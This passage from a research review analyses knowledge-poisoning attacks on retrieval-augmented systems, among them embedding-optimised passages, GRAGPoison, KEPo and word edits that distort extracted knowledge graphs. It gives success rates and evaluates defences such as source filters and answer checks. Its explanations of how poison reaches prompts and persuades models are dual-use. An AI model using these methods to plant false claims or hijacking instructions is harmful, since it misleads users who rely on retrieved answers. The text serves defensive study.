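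Part of the difference between models comes from vector length. With the dot product, an attacker can raise a passage's score by making its vector longer, which helps it for every question whose vector points in roughly the same direction. In their 2025 reproduction, Li and colleagues found that passages optimised against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine passages. For Dragon+, a more resistant retriever, the averages were 70.87 for optimised passages and 65.65 for genuine ones. A filter that discards passages with abnormally long vectors stopped GASLITE's standard passages, but a variant that limited vector length still reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions on a topic. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of length, but DPR uses the dot product and still resists fairly well, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

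How widely a model spreads its vectors may also affect how easily it can be misled. In some models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even two unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that such models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because one passage can then sit close to many questions. In the 2026 study, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation of the same kind on MS MARCO, though from only a handful of models. They also trained a model to spread its vectors out, which lowered the average similarity between its texts from 0.80 to 0.14 but did not make the model steadier when users reworded their questions. They did not test whether it resisted poison better.

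### Attackers who don't have the model

Most embedding-optimised poison works only on the model it was written for. Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimised for one retriever worked against a closely related one on less than 0.5% of questions and against an unrelated one on none. Li and colleagues measured success rates below 1% for every pair of the eight retrievers in the table above. Even Contriever, which is vulnerable to almost any attack written for it, resisted passages written for the others. This poor transfer is the main argument for adding BM25 as a defence. More natural wording may transfer better, since the documents that Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues wrote for SimLM transferred to other models more often than HotFlip's did on most question sets.

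Many companies rent an embedding model from a provider, and anyone else can usually rent the same one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can send text to the model and get vectors back but can't see inside it. The attacker's search samples many short strings, keeps those that bring the passage closest to the question, and samples new ones like them, all without gradients. It needs up to 150,000 calls to the model per question, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage's cheaper model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's.

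Researchers planted one passage for each known question and counted how often it reached the top five results. The passage carried instructions meant to hijack the language model and was unrelated to the question, so it was retrieved only when it included an optimised string. With a string of five to ten tokens, it almost always reached the top five on seven of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, the retrieval rate typically exceeded 80% with about 15 tokens. Copied wording of the same length did worse, reaching only about 20% on ArguAna. On a collection of financial questions, all eight embedding models tested, including the commercial ones, were almost equally vulnerable.

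The attack succeeded less often when several genuine passages closely matched the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A collection with several good answers to a question is therefore harder to poison than one with a single partial answer, even if the second is far larger.

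For ordinary false claims, the gain from optimisation is smaller. Chang and colleagues also planted one false passage per question on NQ, with Llama 2 as the language model. Copying the question into the passage produced the attacker's answer 58% of the time, and using an optimised two-token string instead had the same success rate. A false claim about the right subject is already close to the question, so it takes little optimisation to get it retrieved. Optimisation does let the attacker avoid putting a conspicuous copy of the question in the passage.

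The attacker still has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. Strings optimised on the smallest Qwen3 model worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, but strings optimised on OpenAI's model reached the top five in 74% of cases on average across the models tested. The other studies found transfer rates of less than 1%, probably because their passages had to match a group of unseen questions, while each passage here had to match only one known question.

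Some attackers can't access the embedding model and see only the documents a system returns. In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) collect ranked results from such a system and use them to train a stand-in retriever with a contrastive loss like the one above. The attacker can then use the stand-in's gradients to choose words. The researchers report that this attack outperformed earlier ones on two MS MARCO collections, especially for documents that started far down the ranking. It requires many trial questions, which the system's operator could notice or limit.

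## How graph retrieval weakens ordinary poisoned passages

BM25 and dense retrievers rank passages and give the language model the top ones word for word. Some graph retrievers rewrite the collection before any search, so a poisoned passage has to survive both the rewriting and the ranking. Others keep the original text and only add links between documents. Researchers call both designs graph retrieval, but the two designs present different obstacles to an attacker.

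### Two kinds of graph

In a document-link graph, the nodes are documents or passages, and the links can be citations, hyperlinks, shared names or close matches between vectors. The search typically starts from passages that match the question and then follows their links. At the harbour museum, a question about the lighthouse might lead to a page about Marrow Bay and then to the harbour master's log. If the search reaches a poisoned page, the model receives the false claim exactly as the attacker wrote it. But the attacker also has to get other pages to link to the poisoned one. An archivist is unlikely to link to a page that appeared last week, but software that links pages by shared names would connect it to every page about the lighthouse.

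To build an extracted knowledge graph, a language model reads the collection and records entities, such as people, places and things, and the relations between them. The entities are the graph's nodes. Microsoft's GraphRAG is the best-known system of this kind, and LightRAG is a variant that takes less compute. A false claim enters the graph only if the model records it as an entity, a relation or part of a description.

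Evidence about one kind of graph therefore doesn't apply to the other. Pereira and colleagues tested a document-link graph, so a language model's rewriting cannot explain their result. Experiments on GraphRAG and LightRAG don't show whether following links between documents protects against poisoning.

### Building an extracted graph

Like other systems, GraphRAG first splits documents into chunks. A language model then lists the entities in each chunk and the relations between them, with a short description of each. The graph can have many more entries than there are chunks. In He's LightRAG index of UK building rules, 850 chunks produced 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations.

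*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates the process with a question about how to mitigate Stuxnet, a well-known piece of malware. In the genuine documents, Stuxnet uses DLL injection, a way of making a running program load hostile code, and a security measure called Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL injection. The system has to combine these two relations to find the answer. The poisoned passage skips the middle step and claims that Network Intrusion Prevention and User Training mitigate Stuxnet.

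When a model extracts the graph from a poisoned passage, it may leave out the passage's claim or reword it into something weaker. A question copied into the start of the passage is even less likely to survive. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a question usually lacks a complete triple, which is two entities joined by a relation. The words that raise a poisoned passage in BM25's ranking may therefore add only a few names to the graph.

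Liang and colleagues expected embedding-optimised poison to fail too, because extraction often paraphrases or cuts the optimised words, and the search compares the question with entity descriptions instead of the original chunks. They did not test this. Extraction does not always protect the graph, since *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) found that changing a few words in the source text could badly distort it.

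The software then merges entries for the same entity. If 12 chunks mention Stuxnet, the graph has one Stuxnet node with a description drawn from all 12. Liang and colleagues report that a language model tends to write an accurate description when it is given genuine and poisoned text together, but they don't say how often.

Merging can also help an attacker, because LightRAG's merged descriptions don't record which document each statement came from. The building-rules thesis tested a filter that blocks chunks from unapproved documents. The filter kept the chunks of a genuine, unapproved amendment out of the prompt, but the amendment's distinctive wording still reached the model through entity or relation descriptions for 14 of 16 questions. For two other questions, a poisoned claim written for graph retrieval reached the model the same way in all six prompts that the thesis captured.

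GraphRAG then groups closely linked entities into communities, arranges the communities in a hierarchy and has a language model summarise each one. A poisoned claim with few links to genuine entities may end up in a small community of its own. Chen and colleagues say this often happens to ordinary poisoned passages and causes them to rank low.

How isolated a false claim becomes in the graph should depend on whether it needs a new node. The Stuxnet poison links the malware to a new answer, which may need one. A false date for the Marrow lighthouse can go into the description of the lighthouse's existing node, which may already have dozens of links. The merged description might then give 1871, 1884 or both.

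### Local and global search

Liang and colleagues attacked GraphRAG's local search mode, which handles questions about particular entities. It ranks entities by how similar their descriptions are to the question. In the set-up they attacked, GraphRAG kept the top five entities and up to five relations. It limited the context to 3,000 tokens, with half reserved for source text and a tenth for community summaries.

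To choose relations, GraphRAG collects every relation that involves at least one selected entity. It puts relations between two selected entities first, then those with only one, and ranks the relations in each group by their entities' degrees (the number of links each entity has). It ranks communities by how many selected entities they contain.

Suppose Stuxnet has 5 links, DLL injection has 12 and User Training has 1, and the software adds the link counts of the two entities in each relation. The genuine relation between Stuxnet and DLL injection then totals 17, and the poisoned relation between Stuxnet and User Training totals 6. The table shows how the order of the two relations depends on which entities the search has selected.

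| Selected along with Stuxnet | Genuine relation | Poisoned relation | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLL injection | both entities selected | one selected | genuine |
| DLL injection and User Training | both selected, total 17 | both selected, total 6 | genuine |
| User Training | one selected | both selected | poisoned |

Liang and colleagues argue that the resistance comes from degree, because an established entity such as DLL injection probably has many links and a newly planted one has few. This explanation applies to the second row, but in the third row the poisoned relation ranks higher whatever the degrees are. This could be because the question asks about mitigation and never mentions DLL injection, while the planted description of User Training may mention both mitigation and Stuxnet. Even in the second row, the poisoned relation reaches the model unless at least five others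 rank above it.

The example may also overstate how isolated the poison is. User Training and Network Intrusion Prevention may already have had many links in the graph, since both are standard entries in ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques that supplied the experiment's cybersecurity documents.

Local search can also give the model the original text of a poisoned passage, because its context includes source chunks as well as descriptions. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the protection for local search when they write that building the graph keeps injected text from going directly to the model.

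Global search handles broad questions about the whole collection. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how GraphRAG writes a partial answer from each relevant community summary and then combines these answers. Chen and colleagues explain that the search ranks communities by how relevant their summaries are to the question. A few planted sentences are unlikely to change a large community's summary much. If they form a small community instead, it may rank too low to contribute, or it may supply only one of many partial answers.

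### LightRAG and HippoRAG 2

According to *PathRAG* (2025), LightRAG builds its graph with GraphRAG's method but doesn't use community summaries. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) reports that LightRAG runs one vector search over entities and another over relations, then adds their neighbours in the graph. LightRAG then trims the results to a token limit, finds the source chunks they came from and puts everything in the prompt.

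LightRAG also has local and global modes, but defines them differently. The local mode starts from entities, and the global mode starts from relations and themes. The version that He tested has a hybrid mode that combines both with an ordinary vector search over chunks. That search can still retrieve a poisoned passage that contributes nothing to the graph.

That is probably why the graph did so little to keep poisoned passages out in the thesis. They appeared alongside the genuine evidence instead of replacing it. With one planted passage per question, answers cited about 4.5 sources on average, including the poisoned one. With five, they cited about 12, almost five of them poisoned and seven genuine.

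HippoRAG 2 also extracts entities and relations, but it uses the graph to rank the original passages. It finds relations that match the question, then spreads their scores along the graph's links to related passages. It has no separate local and global modes. Because the model reads the original passages, extraction can affect whether a poisoned passage ranks high but not reword its claim. Of the three systems, HippoRAG 2 is the closest to a document-link graph.

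### The first experiment in *GraphRAG under Fire*

Liang and colleagues compared GraphRAG and LightRAG with an ordinary RAG system that searches chunks by vector similarity. For each question, they planted five *PoisonedRAG* passages that copy the question, each at most 30 tokens long. GPT-4o-mini generated the answers.

They chose questions that require combining two facts, arguing that standard sets such as NQ don't fully use a graph's abilities. One of their four question sets came from MuSiQue. The others covered geography, medicine and cybersecurity, with documents from Wikipedia, a medical knowledge graph and ATT&CK. Each set had about 300 questions. The table shows the share of questions answered wrongly under attack.

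| Question set | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

The graph systems did better than ordinary RAG on every question set, by between 10 and 34 percentage points, but they still answered more than half of the questions wrongly. On the geography set, which model wrote the poisoned passages mattered more than whether the system used a graph. When the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote them instead of GPT-4o, GraphRAG's share of wrong answers fell from 59.3% to 34.7%, a drop twice as large as the difference between GraphRAG and ordinary RAG.

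The main problem is that any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, including one the system would have given without the attack. Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the attacked questions each system answered correctly beforehand. Their figure of 100% clean accuracy covers other questions and measures whether the answers to them changed after the poisoning.

Errors of this kind could create a gap between two equally vulnerable systems. Suppose that ordinary RAG gets 50% of questions wrong before any attack and GraphRAG gets 10% wrong, and that the poison then makes half of each system's correct answers wrong. The reported attack success rates would be 75% and 55%.

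Ordinary RAG may well have made more errors to begin with, because Liang and colleagues wrote the questions in a way that favoured GraphRAG. For the three specialist sets, they let GraphRAG build its graph, chose a path of two relations from it and had a language model turn the path into a question. The graph therefore always contained the path to the answer. The question could not name the middle entity, which makes the second fact harder to find by vector similarity.

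Unless the poison corrected some answers, the Llama result means that GraphRAG was wrong about at most roughly 34.7% of the geography questions before the attack. The better-written poison must then have caused at least about 25 percentage points of its 59.3%. We have no similar limit for ordinary RAG, so the real difference between the two systems remains unknown.

The paper also reports a targeted version of the attack, which counts only the attacker's chosen answer. This would largely solve the problem, but the paper gives no targeted results for ordinary RAG. Its targeted *PoisonedRAG* figures for GraphRAG are also identical to those in the table on all four sets, which would be correct only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

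Chen and colleagues measure this better by reporting both the usual success rate and the rate among questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. They too found that ordinary poisoned passages were less effective against GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 than against ordinary RAG, so graph retrieval probably does resist them, even if the table's figures for the size of the effect are inaccurate.

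The amount of retrieved material may have differed as well. *GraphRAG under Fire* lists a query setting of 3 for ordinary RAG and 60 for LightRAG, apparently the number of items retrieved. If each poisoned text became its own chunk, five of them could fill all three places in ordinary RAG and leave no genuine evidence. In LightRAG, they would share the prompt with much more genuine material. Zou and colleagues found that ordinary RAG can get some of the same benefit by retrieving more chunks.

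### Which explanations have been tested?

Liang and colleagues report no test that isolates any of their proposed reasons why graph retrieval weakens ordinary poisoned passages. They could have tested whether extraction drops false claims by searching the finished graph for each one and counting how many were missing. They could also have tested the effect of degree by running the same search on the same graph without ranking by degree.

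The paper's ablations, which remove or vary one part at a time, test GRAGPoison, its own attack on graph systems. The attack worked much better when extra planted text linked its false entity to others, while repeating the existing text barely helped. This suggests that links matter more than the amount of text. But the extra text also adds new false statements and enlarges the poisoned community, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of links. It also doesn't show that ordinary poisoned passages failed because they lacked links.

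Degree may also be less helpful outside the experiment. The geography graph had 2,744 entities but only 599 relations, so at least 1,546 entities had no links at all. Because the questions followed existing relations, the genuine answers always involved linked entities. A real user might ask about an unlinked entity, and a planted claim would then face no competing answer with more links.

Some evidence suggests that GraphRAG's community summaries weaken ordinary poisoned passages. Chen and colleagues found that these passages were less effective in GraphRAG's global search than in its local search. But they found the same difference in LightRAG, which has no community summaries, so the summaries can't be the whole explanation.

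Chen and colleagues also argue that false claims fit badly into a graph because they are surprising given the facts already there. They define this surprise as conditional perplexity:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here X is the existing text, Y is the new claim and |Y| is its length in tokens. If every token of a claim has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 10. The argument relies on assumptions about these probabilities. GraphRAG's ranking rules don't use perplexity, so the argument might help explain why a language model disregards a false claim it has read, but not why the search would fail to retrieve it.

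The thesis on building rules comes closest to comparing results with and without a graph, and poisoning appeared to do more damage with the graph on. The test added five poisoned passages to LightRAG for each question, all of which copied the question. With the graph off, leaving only vector search over chunks, the system answered 53 of the 75 attacked questions correctly (71%). With the graph on, 60% of answers to the same questions lacked the correct value, so at most 40% could have been correct. The two runs differed in scoring and number of repeats, so the thesis doesn't treat them as a controlled test. Still, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that an extracted graph always protects against ordinary poison. The false claims were mostly changed numbers, such as the width of a staircase, which can enter the description of an existing entity without needing their own node.

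## Attacks written for graph retrieval

An attacker who knows that a system builds a knowledge graph can tailor an attack to the graph instead of relying on passages written for ordinary retrieval. Some attacks add documents whose false claims fit well into the graph, and others change a few words in existing documents. Researchers have tested these attacks on extracted graphs, so the results provide little evidence about document-link graphs.

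### How an attacker adapts to the graph

Question-copying poison gives a false answer to a single question, whereas GRAGPoison, which Liang and colleagues designed for graph systems, replaces a fact that several answers depend on. For example, the answers to how to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both depend on the relation between Stuxnet and DLL injection. If planted text leads the system to link Stuxnet to a different hacking technique, Process Hollowing, both answers will probably be wrong. The attacker doesn't need to lie about how to stop Process Hollowing, because even accurate advice on it wouldn't address the technique Stuxnet uses.

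The attacker in this study can't see the graph or the genuine documents. Instead, the attacker uses a language model to infer which facts the target questions probably share, then picks a small set of relations that covers all of the questions. The more the questions overlap, the fewer relations the attacker needs, so the method has no advantage for someone who only wants to change one fact, such as the date of the Marrow lighthouse.

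The false relation also has to reach the model's prompt, so the attacker plants more text linking the false entity to several supporting entities, and those entities to Stuxnet. This raises the false entity's degree and can also push the genuine relation out of the prompt. Suppose GraphRAG's local search selects Stuxnet, Process Hollowing and three supporting entities. The planted text then supplies seven relations between selected entities: one between Stuxnet and Process Hollowing, and two for each supporting entity. GraphRAG ranks relations between selected entities first and keeps only five, so it leaves out the relation between Stuxnet and DLL injection, however many links DLL injection has.

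Even then, the prompt may contain the genuine fact in source text. GRAGPoison therefore presents the false claim as an update: Stuxnet used DLL injection until a certain date and has since changed. The two claims no longer contradict each other, and the model may favor the false one because it appears more recent. Liang and colleagues chose dates after the model's training cutoff so that it would rely less on what it learned in training. This part of the attack doesn't depend on the graph, so it could equally strengthen a passage aimed at BM25 or a dense retriever.

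### How well GRAGPoison worked

Liang and colleagues tested GRAGPoison on the same GraphRAG system and question sets they had used for ordinary poison. For each false relation, they planted three versions of the claim and five supporting statements. The table shows the share of questions that GraphRAG answered wrongly when GPT-4o wrote the poison.

| Question set | Question-copying poison | GRAGPoison | Questions affected per false relation |
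|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

These figures again include any questions that GraphRAG would have got wrong without an attack. But both attacks targeted the same system and used the same questions, so existing errors can't explain the difference of 32 percentage points on MuSiQue. The false relation also appeared in GraphRAG's reasoning for 92% of the MuSiQue questions. When Liang and colleagues counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success, GRAGPoison still succeeded on 74–95% of questions, depending on the question set.

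GRAGPoison also needed less text, using 105 tokens per question on the geography set compared with 154 for ordinary poison. The paper's introduction reports a 68% reduction, but 105 is 68% of 154, so the reduction is 32%.

In a test where the attacker knew the graph, increasing the number of statements supporting a false relation from zero to three raised success by 40–60%, while going from five to ten added only 1%. If these figures are percentage points, a false relation without supporting statements did worse than ordinary poison on every question set.

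Presenting the planted change as a later update also helped the attack. The full attack had an average success rate of 88.5%, which fell by 18 points when the planted text no longer placed the change after the original fact. The drop was 33 points on the cybersecurity set and 5 on the medical one. In another version of the attack, leaving out the reason for the change lowered success by 12 points on average. Some of GRAGPoison's advantage over ordinary poison may come from a more persuasive story rather than better use of the graph.

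Attackers who knew the graph succeeded only 2–8 percentage points more often, and a larger collection gave little protection. GRAGPoison succeeded on 92.5% of questions when the graph covered a quarter of the MuSiQue documents and on 89.2% when it covered all of them. Liang and colleagues did not test GRAGPoison on ordinary RAG, so their results don't show whether a graph makes a system more or less vulnerable to it.

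### KEPo on ordinary and graph systems

Chen and colleagues made that comparison and added their own attack, KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison). The attacker first asks the system the target question to learn its usual answer. The planted text then says that this answer replaced an earlier belief and that newer findings have since replaced that answer. Because the text repeats the genuine fact, its false claim connects to entities already in the graph.

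The basic version plants one text per question. A second version, KEPo-Multi, also adds made-up links between texts written for different questions, so that these texts form a larger community in the graph.

The tests used MuSiQue and two other question sets, one about little-known fiction from before the 20th century and one about cancer guidelines. For GraphRAG, Chen and colleagues used a simplified version called nano-GraphRAG. GPT-4o judged each reply, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply supported the attacker's answer without contradicting it elsewhere. The table gives averages over the three sets. Its last column covers only questions the system had answered correctly before the attack.

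| System | Question-copying poison | GRAGPoison | KEPo-Multi | KEPo-Multi, previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 73.1% | 63.5% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 27.8% |

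Every attack did worse on the graph systems than on ordinary RAG, including the two designed for graphs. KEPo narrowed the gap a lot, and its success rate on GraphRAG's local search was only 8 points lower than on ordinary RAG. But the gap was 15.5 points among questions the systems had answered correctly before the attack, which is the better measure of the damage it did.

Attacks written for ordinary RAG can also work on graph retrieval. CorruptRAG, a single-passage attack of this kind, averaged 54.1% on GraphRAG's local search and 57.8% on LightRAG's. On average, it matched or beat GRAGPoison in every graph set-up.

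Individual results varied widely around the averages. On MuSiQue, KEPo-Multi succeeded on 83.9% of questions with GraphRAG's local search and 86.1% with ordinary RAG, so the graph gave almost no protection. With global search over the same kind of graph, the attack succeeded on only 10.7%. This protection seems to be real, because the rate was just 7.1% among the questions that global search had answered correctly. Global search is a poor fit for MuSiQue's narrow factual questions and may have failed to answer many of them, which could otherwise have explained the low rate.

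Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success of global search to ranking, since a little planted text can't dominate the summary of a large community. Their LightRAG results on the cancer guidelines don't fit this explanation well. In global search, the basic version of KEPo reached the top ten results for 78% of questions but succeeded on only 43%, while in local search it reached the top ten for 69% and succeeded on 57%. Something after the ranking must have made global search more resistant in these tests. In both modes, the poison ranked first for only about 5% of questions, so it usually worked from a lower rank.

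Much of KEPo's success comes from its story of how one belief led to the next. With LightRAG's local search on the fiction questions, the full text succeeded 63.3% of the time. Without the story, the rate fell to 36.6%, almost the same as for five poisoned passages that copy the question (36.8%). The invented links between texts for different questions mattered much less, raising the average success rate on GraphRAG's local search from 72.2% to 73.1%.

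### Why GRAGPoison did worse in the second study

GRAGPoison had a lower success rate against GraphRAG in tests by Chen and colleagues than in its own paper. On MuSiQue, the rate was 89.2% in the original paper and 80.2% in the later tests of local search. The gap was much larger on medical questions, where the rate fell from 75.8% to 28.7%.

The success criteria explain some of this. Liang and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success in their main test. In one of their examples, the question was which medication suits a patient with three symptoms. The poison changed the diagnosis from polycystic ovary syndrome to Cushing's syndrome, and GraphRAG then listed drugs for both. Liang and colleagues present this as a disturbed answer, but Chen and colleagues would probably have counted it as a failed attack, because the reply still supports the original diagnosis.

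The criteria can't be the whole explanation, since the stricter rule also applied to MuSiQue and the rate there stayed high. The medical data were also very different. Liang and colleagues generated short sentences from a medical database, each stating one fact about a disease or drug, and wrote their questions from paths in the resulting graph. A false relation fits easily into such data. The cancer guidelines are long documents, and some of the questions about them require a list. The correct answer to one, about the main methods of diagnosing rectal cancer and monitoring patients afterwards, names several tests. Replacing a single relation would leave most of that answer intact.

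Chen and colleagues also allowed GRAGPoison one planted text per question, while the original attack used eight per relation. They wrote their own version of the attack from its published description, so it may not match the original in every detail.

### Changing a few words in existing documents

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* presents two attacks that add no documents. The targeted attack finds the part of the graph where a change would most affect the answers to particular questions. It then uses a language model to alter facts or tone in a few of the passages that part was built from. The universal attack tries to damage the whole graph by changing pronouns and other words that show when two mentions refer to the same thing. If a museum page calls the same woman "the founder" in one paragraph and "a patron" in the next, the software may record two people and split the facts about her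 between them.

The targeted attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*. Its average success rate across that book and two Wikipedia pages was 91.3%, compared with 70.4% for adding ordinary poisoned text. The universal attack changed 60 words in a text of 134,072 and cut accuracy from 95% to 50% for GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% for LightRAG.

These were small tests, each with a single document as the whole collection and 20–30 questions. The paper's introduction makes the targeted attack look subtler than it usually was. It highlights a case with 48 changed words, but that was the minimum for *The Little Prince*, where the average was 155. On the two Wikipedia pages, which are less than half as long, the average was about 330.

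Both attacks require more access than the others in this section, because the attacker must be able to edit genuine documents that the system trusts. This is possible on an open wiki but not in most company archives. The targeted attack also seems to need the graph, because it ranks communities by how central the target entity is in them, although the paper's threat model gives the attacker no access to the graph. An attacker might be able to build a similar graph from public text, but the paper doesn't test this. Chen and colleagues left the targeted attack out of their comparison because it requires access to the database.

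The researchers did not test either attack on ordinary RAG. The universal attack would probably do much less damage there, since BM25 and dense retrievers don't merge mentions of the same person into one entry. But any retriever would probably return a passage with a changed fact, because the passage keeps nearly all the words that made it rank high and the true version is gone.

### Text and graph poisoning with the same budget

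The master's thesis by He compares text and graph poisoning on the same LightRAG index of UK building rules, with each attack planting five passages per question. Its hypotheses and tests were pre-registered, that is, fixed before the first attack. One hypothesis was that graph poisoning would succeed more often, because the graph would partly protect against text poisoning.

Contrary to the prediction, text poisoning succeeded more often than graph poisoning, on 33 of 150 questions (22%) compared with 22 (15%). An attack counted as successful if the attacker's value appeared and the correct one was missing in at least two of three runs. Only text poisoning succeeded on 20 of the questions, and only graph poisoning on nine. A gap at least this large in that direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which did not meet the strict threshold the thesis had set for its group of seven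 tests. The prediction clearly failed, but the evidence that text poisoning works better is weaker.

The comparison also left out some of what makes graph attacks effective. The text poison copied the question, but the graph poison did not. Instead of a story about a later update, the graph poison used a claim that a rule applied in different circumstances. The author chose this design to isolate the effect of targeting the graph. The result doesn't apply to GRAGPoison or KEPo in full, because both depend heavily on a story about a later update.

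A smaller test in the thesis used fake notices of 2026 amendments, each changing one value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. In all 18 answers, LightRAG repeated the false value and treated the amendment as current. None of these answers counted as a successful attack, because they also mentioned the old value. A typical reply gave 800 mm as the width in the 2019 edition and 900 mm as the amended width. A builder would follow the false figure, but the scoring rule marked many of these replies as correct.

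Text poisoning reduced LightRAG's accuracy even with the graph removed. The system correctly answered 65 of the 71 targeted questions it attempted before poisoning, and 53 of the 75 it attempted afterwards.

### False claims that lose their source

The thesis then tested three defences against graph poisoning, alone and in combination. A source filter allowed only chunks from documents on an approved list into the prompt. A graph check removed relations that contradicted a table of known values. An answer check compared each sentence of the reply with its cited evidence and withheld the reply if the evidence did not support it. The test used 72 poisoned questions and 78 unpoisoned ones. The accuracy figures in the table count refusals as wrong.

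| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Accuracy, poisoned questions | Accuracy, unpoisoned questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The last combination had the lowest attack success, but it refused so many questions that it gave fewer than half as many correct answers to poisoned questions as the undefended system did. All four combinations that included the answer check refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions. The check never identified a false claim as false in the main test. It withheld replies because it could not confirm them. One reason was that LightRAG cites whole files, so the check had to compare each sentence with many unrelated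 chunks.

The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table of known values covered only about half of the questions, and the poisoned text misstated when a rule applied instead of contradicting a number. Even when the check removed a relation, the poisoned chunks could still reach the prompt.

The source filter was by far the most useful defense. It can remove a poisoned chunk, but not the same claim in LightRAG's entity and relation descriptions, which don't record their source. BM25 and ordinary dense retrieval don't have this gap. With the filter on, five of the 216 replies to poisoned questions still gave the attacker's value, and none of those five cited a planted passage. The descriptions are the likely source of that value, since no reply met the same test for success in 450 runs on a clean index.

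The same gap let through the genuine amendment that the author had left off the approved list. LightRAG still correctly answered 17 of 20 questions that depended on the amendment, compared with 3 of 20 when it was not in the index. An operator who wants to keep a document out of the answers therefore has to reject it before the software builds the graph.

### Other defences

Rewording the user's question does little against graph attacks, though it can defeat a poisoned document that relies on a copy of the question under BM25. Rewording lowered GRAGPoison's success by at most 3 points and KEPo's by less than half a point. Both attacks rely on the entities in a question, which usually stay the same when someone rewords it.

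Liang and colleagues had more success with trust labels. They rated every text in the MuSiQue collection, giving genuine sources 5 out of 5 and questionable ones 3 out of 5, and GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. To apply such labels, an operator must already be able to tell which sources are questionable.

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, a system that tries to repair the retrieved part of the graph before it reaches the model. HoG-GRAG splits a question into steps and checks for inconsistencies at each one. For the Stuxnet question, the first step would be to find which technique the malware uses, and the second would be to find how to mitigate that technique. The system removes entities and relations that appear to be poisoned and adds only the evidence needed to fill the gap. In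 tests on several GraphRAG configurations, it recovered "a large fraction of the lost performance".

Repairing the evidence could avoid the mass refusals in He's thesis. But it is hard to decide which of two conflicting facts to remove, especially when the false one comes with a plausible explanation of why it replaced the other. Splitting up the question may also help little when answering it takes only one step, as with the date of the Marrow lighthouse.

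## One experiment with BM25, dense and graph retrieval

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of retriever, or compared ordinary RAG with one kind of graph. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues ran BM25, a dense retriever and a graph retriever on the same questions with the same kind of poison. Poison reached the prompt slightly less often with the dense retriever than with BM25, and much less often with the graph retriever. Fewer attacks succeeded with the dense and graph retrievers than with BM25. But changing the language model made a bigger difference than changing the retriever, and on one of the two question sets, neither alternative to BM25 helped much.

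### The set-up

The study used 100 pairs of questions, each made up of a HotpotQA question and an MS MARCO question with a similar meaning. The dense retriever was BGE, a family of embedding models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the graph retriever used a document-link graph. The researchers varied seven factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Question set | HotpotQA, MS MARCO |
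| Retriever | BM25, BGE, graph |
| Retrieval depth (k) | 2, 3, 5 |
| Databases | one, poisoned; two, one of them poisoned; two, both poisoned |
| Chunk size | 512 or 768 tokens |
| Overlap between chunks | 64 or 100 tokens |
| Language model | Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b |

The researchers tested all 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations of these settings. They therefore tested each retriever with the same 144 combinations of the other settings. If graph retrieval does better than BM25 on average, the reason can't be that it had a smaller k or an easier question set.

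### How to read the results

Pereira and colleagues summarised the 432 results with a linear regression for each measure. For exposure, the model has the form

$$\text{exposure}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{dense}}D+\beta_{\text{graph}}G+\beta_{3}K_3+\beta_{5}K_5+\dots+\varepsilon$$

D is 1 for configurations that use the dense retriever and 0 for all others. G is the equivalent variable for the graph, and K₃ and K₅ are the equivalents for retrieval depths of 3 and 5. The dots stand for the remaining factors, and ε is the variation the model does not explain.

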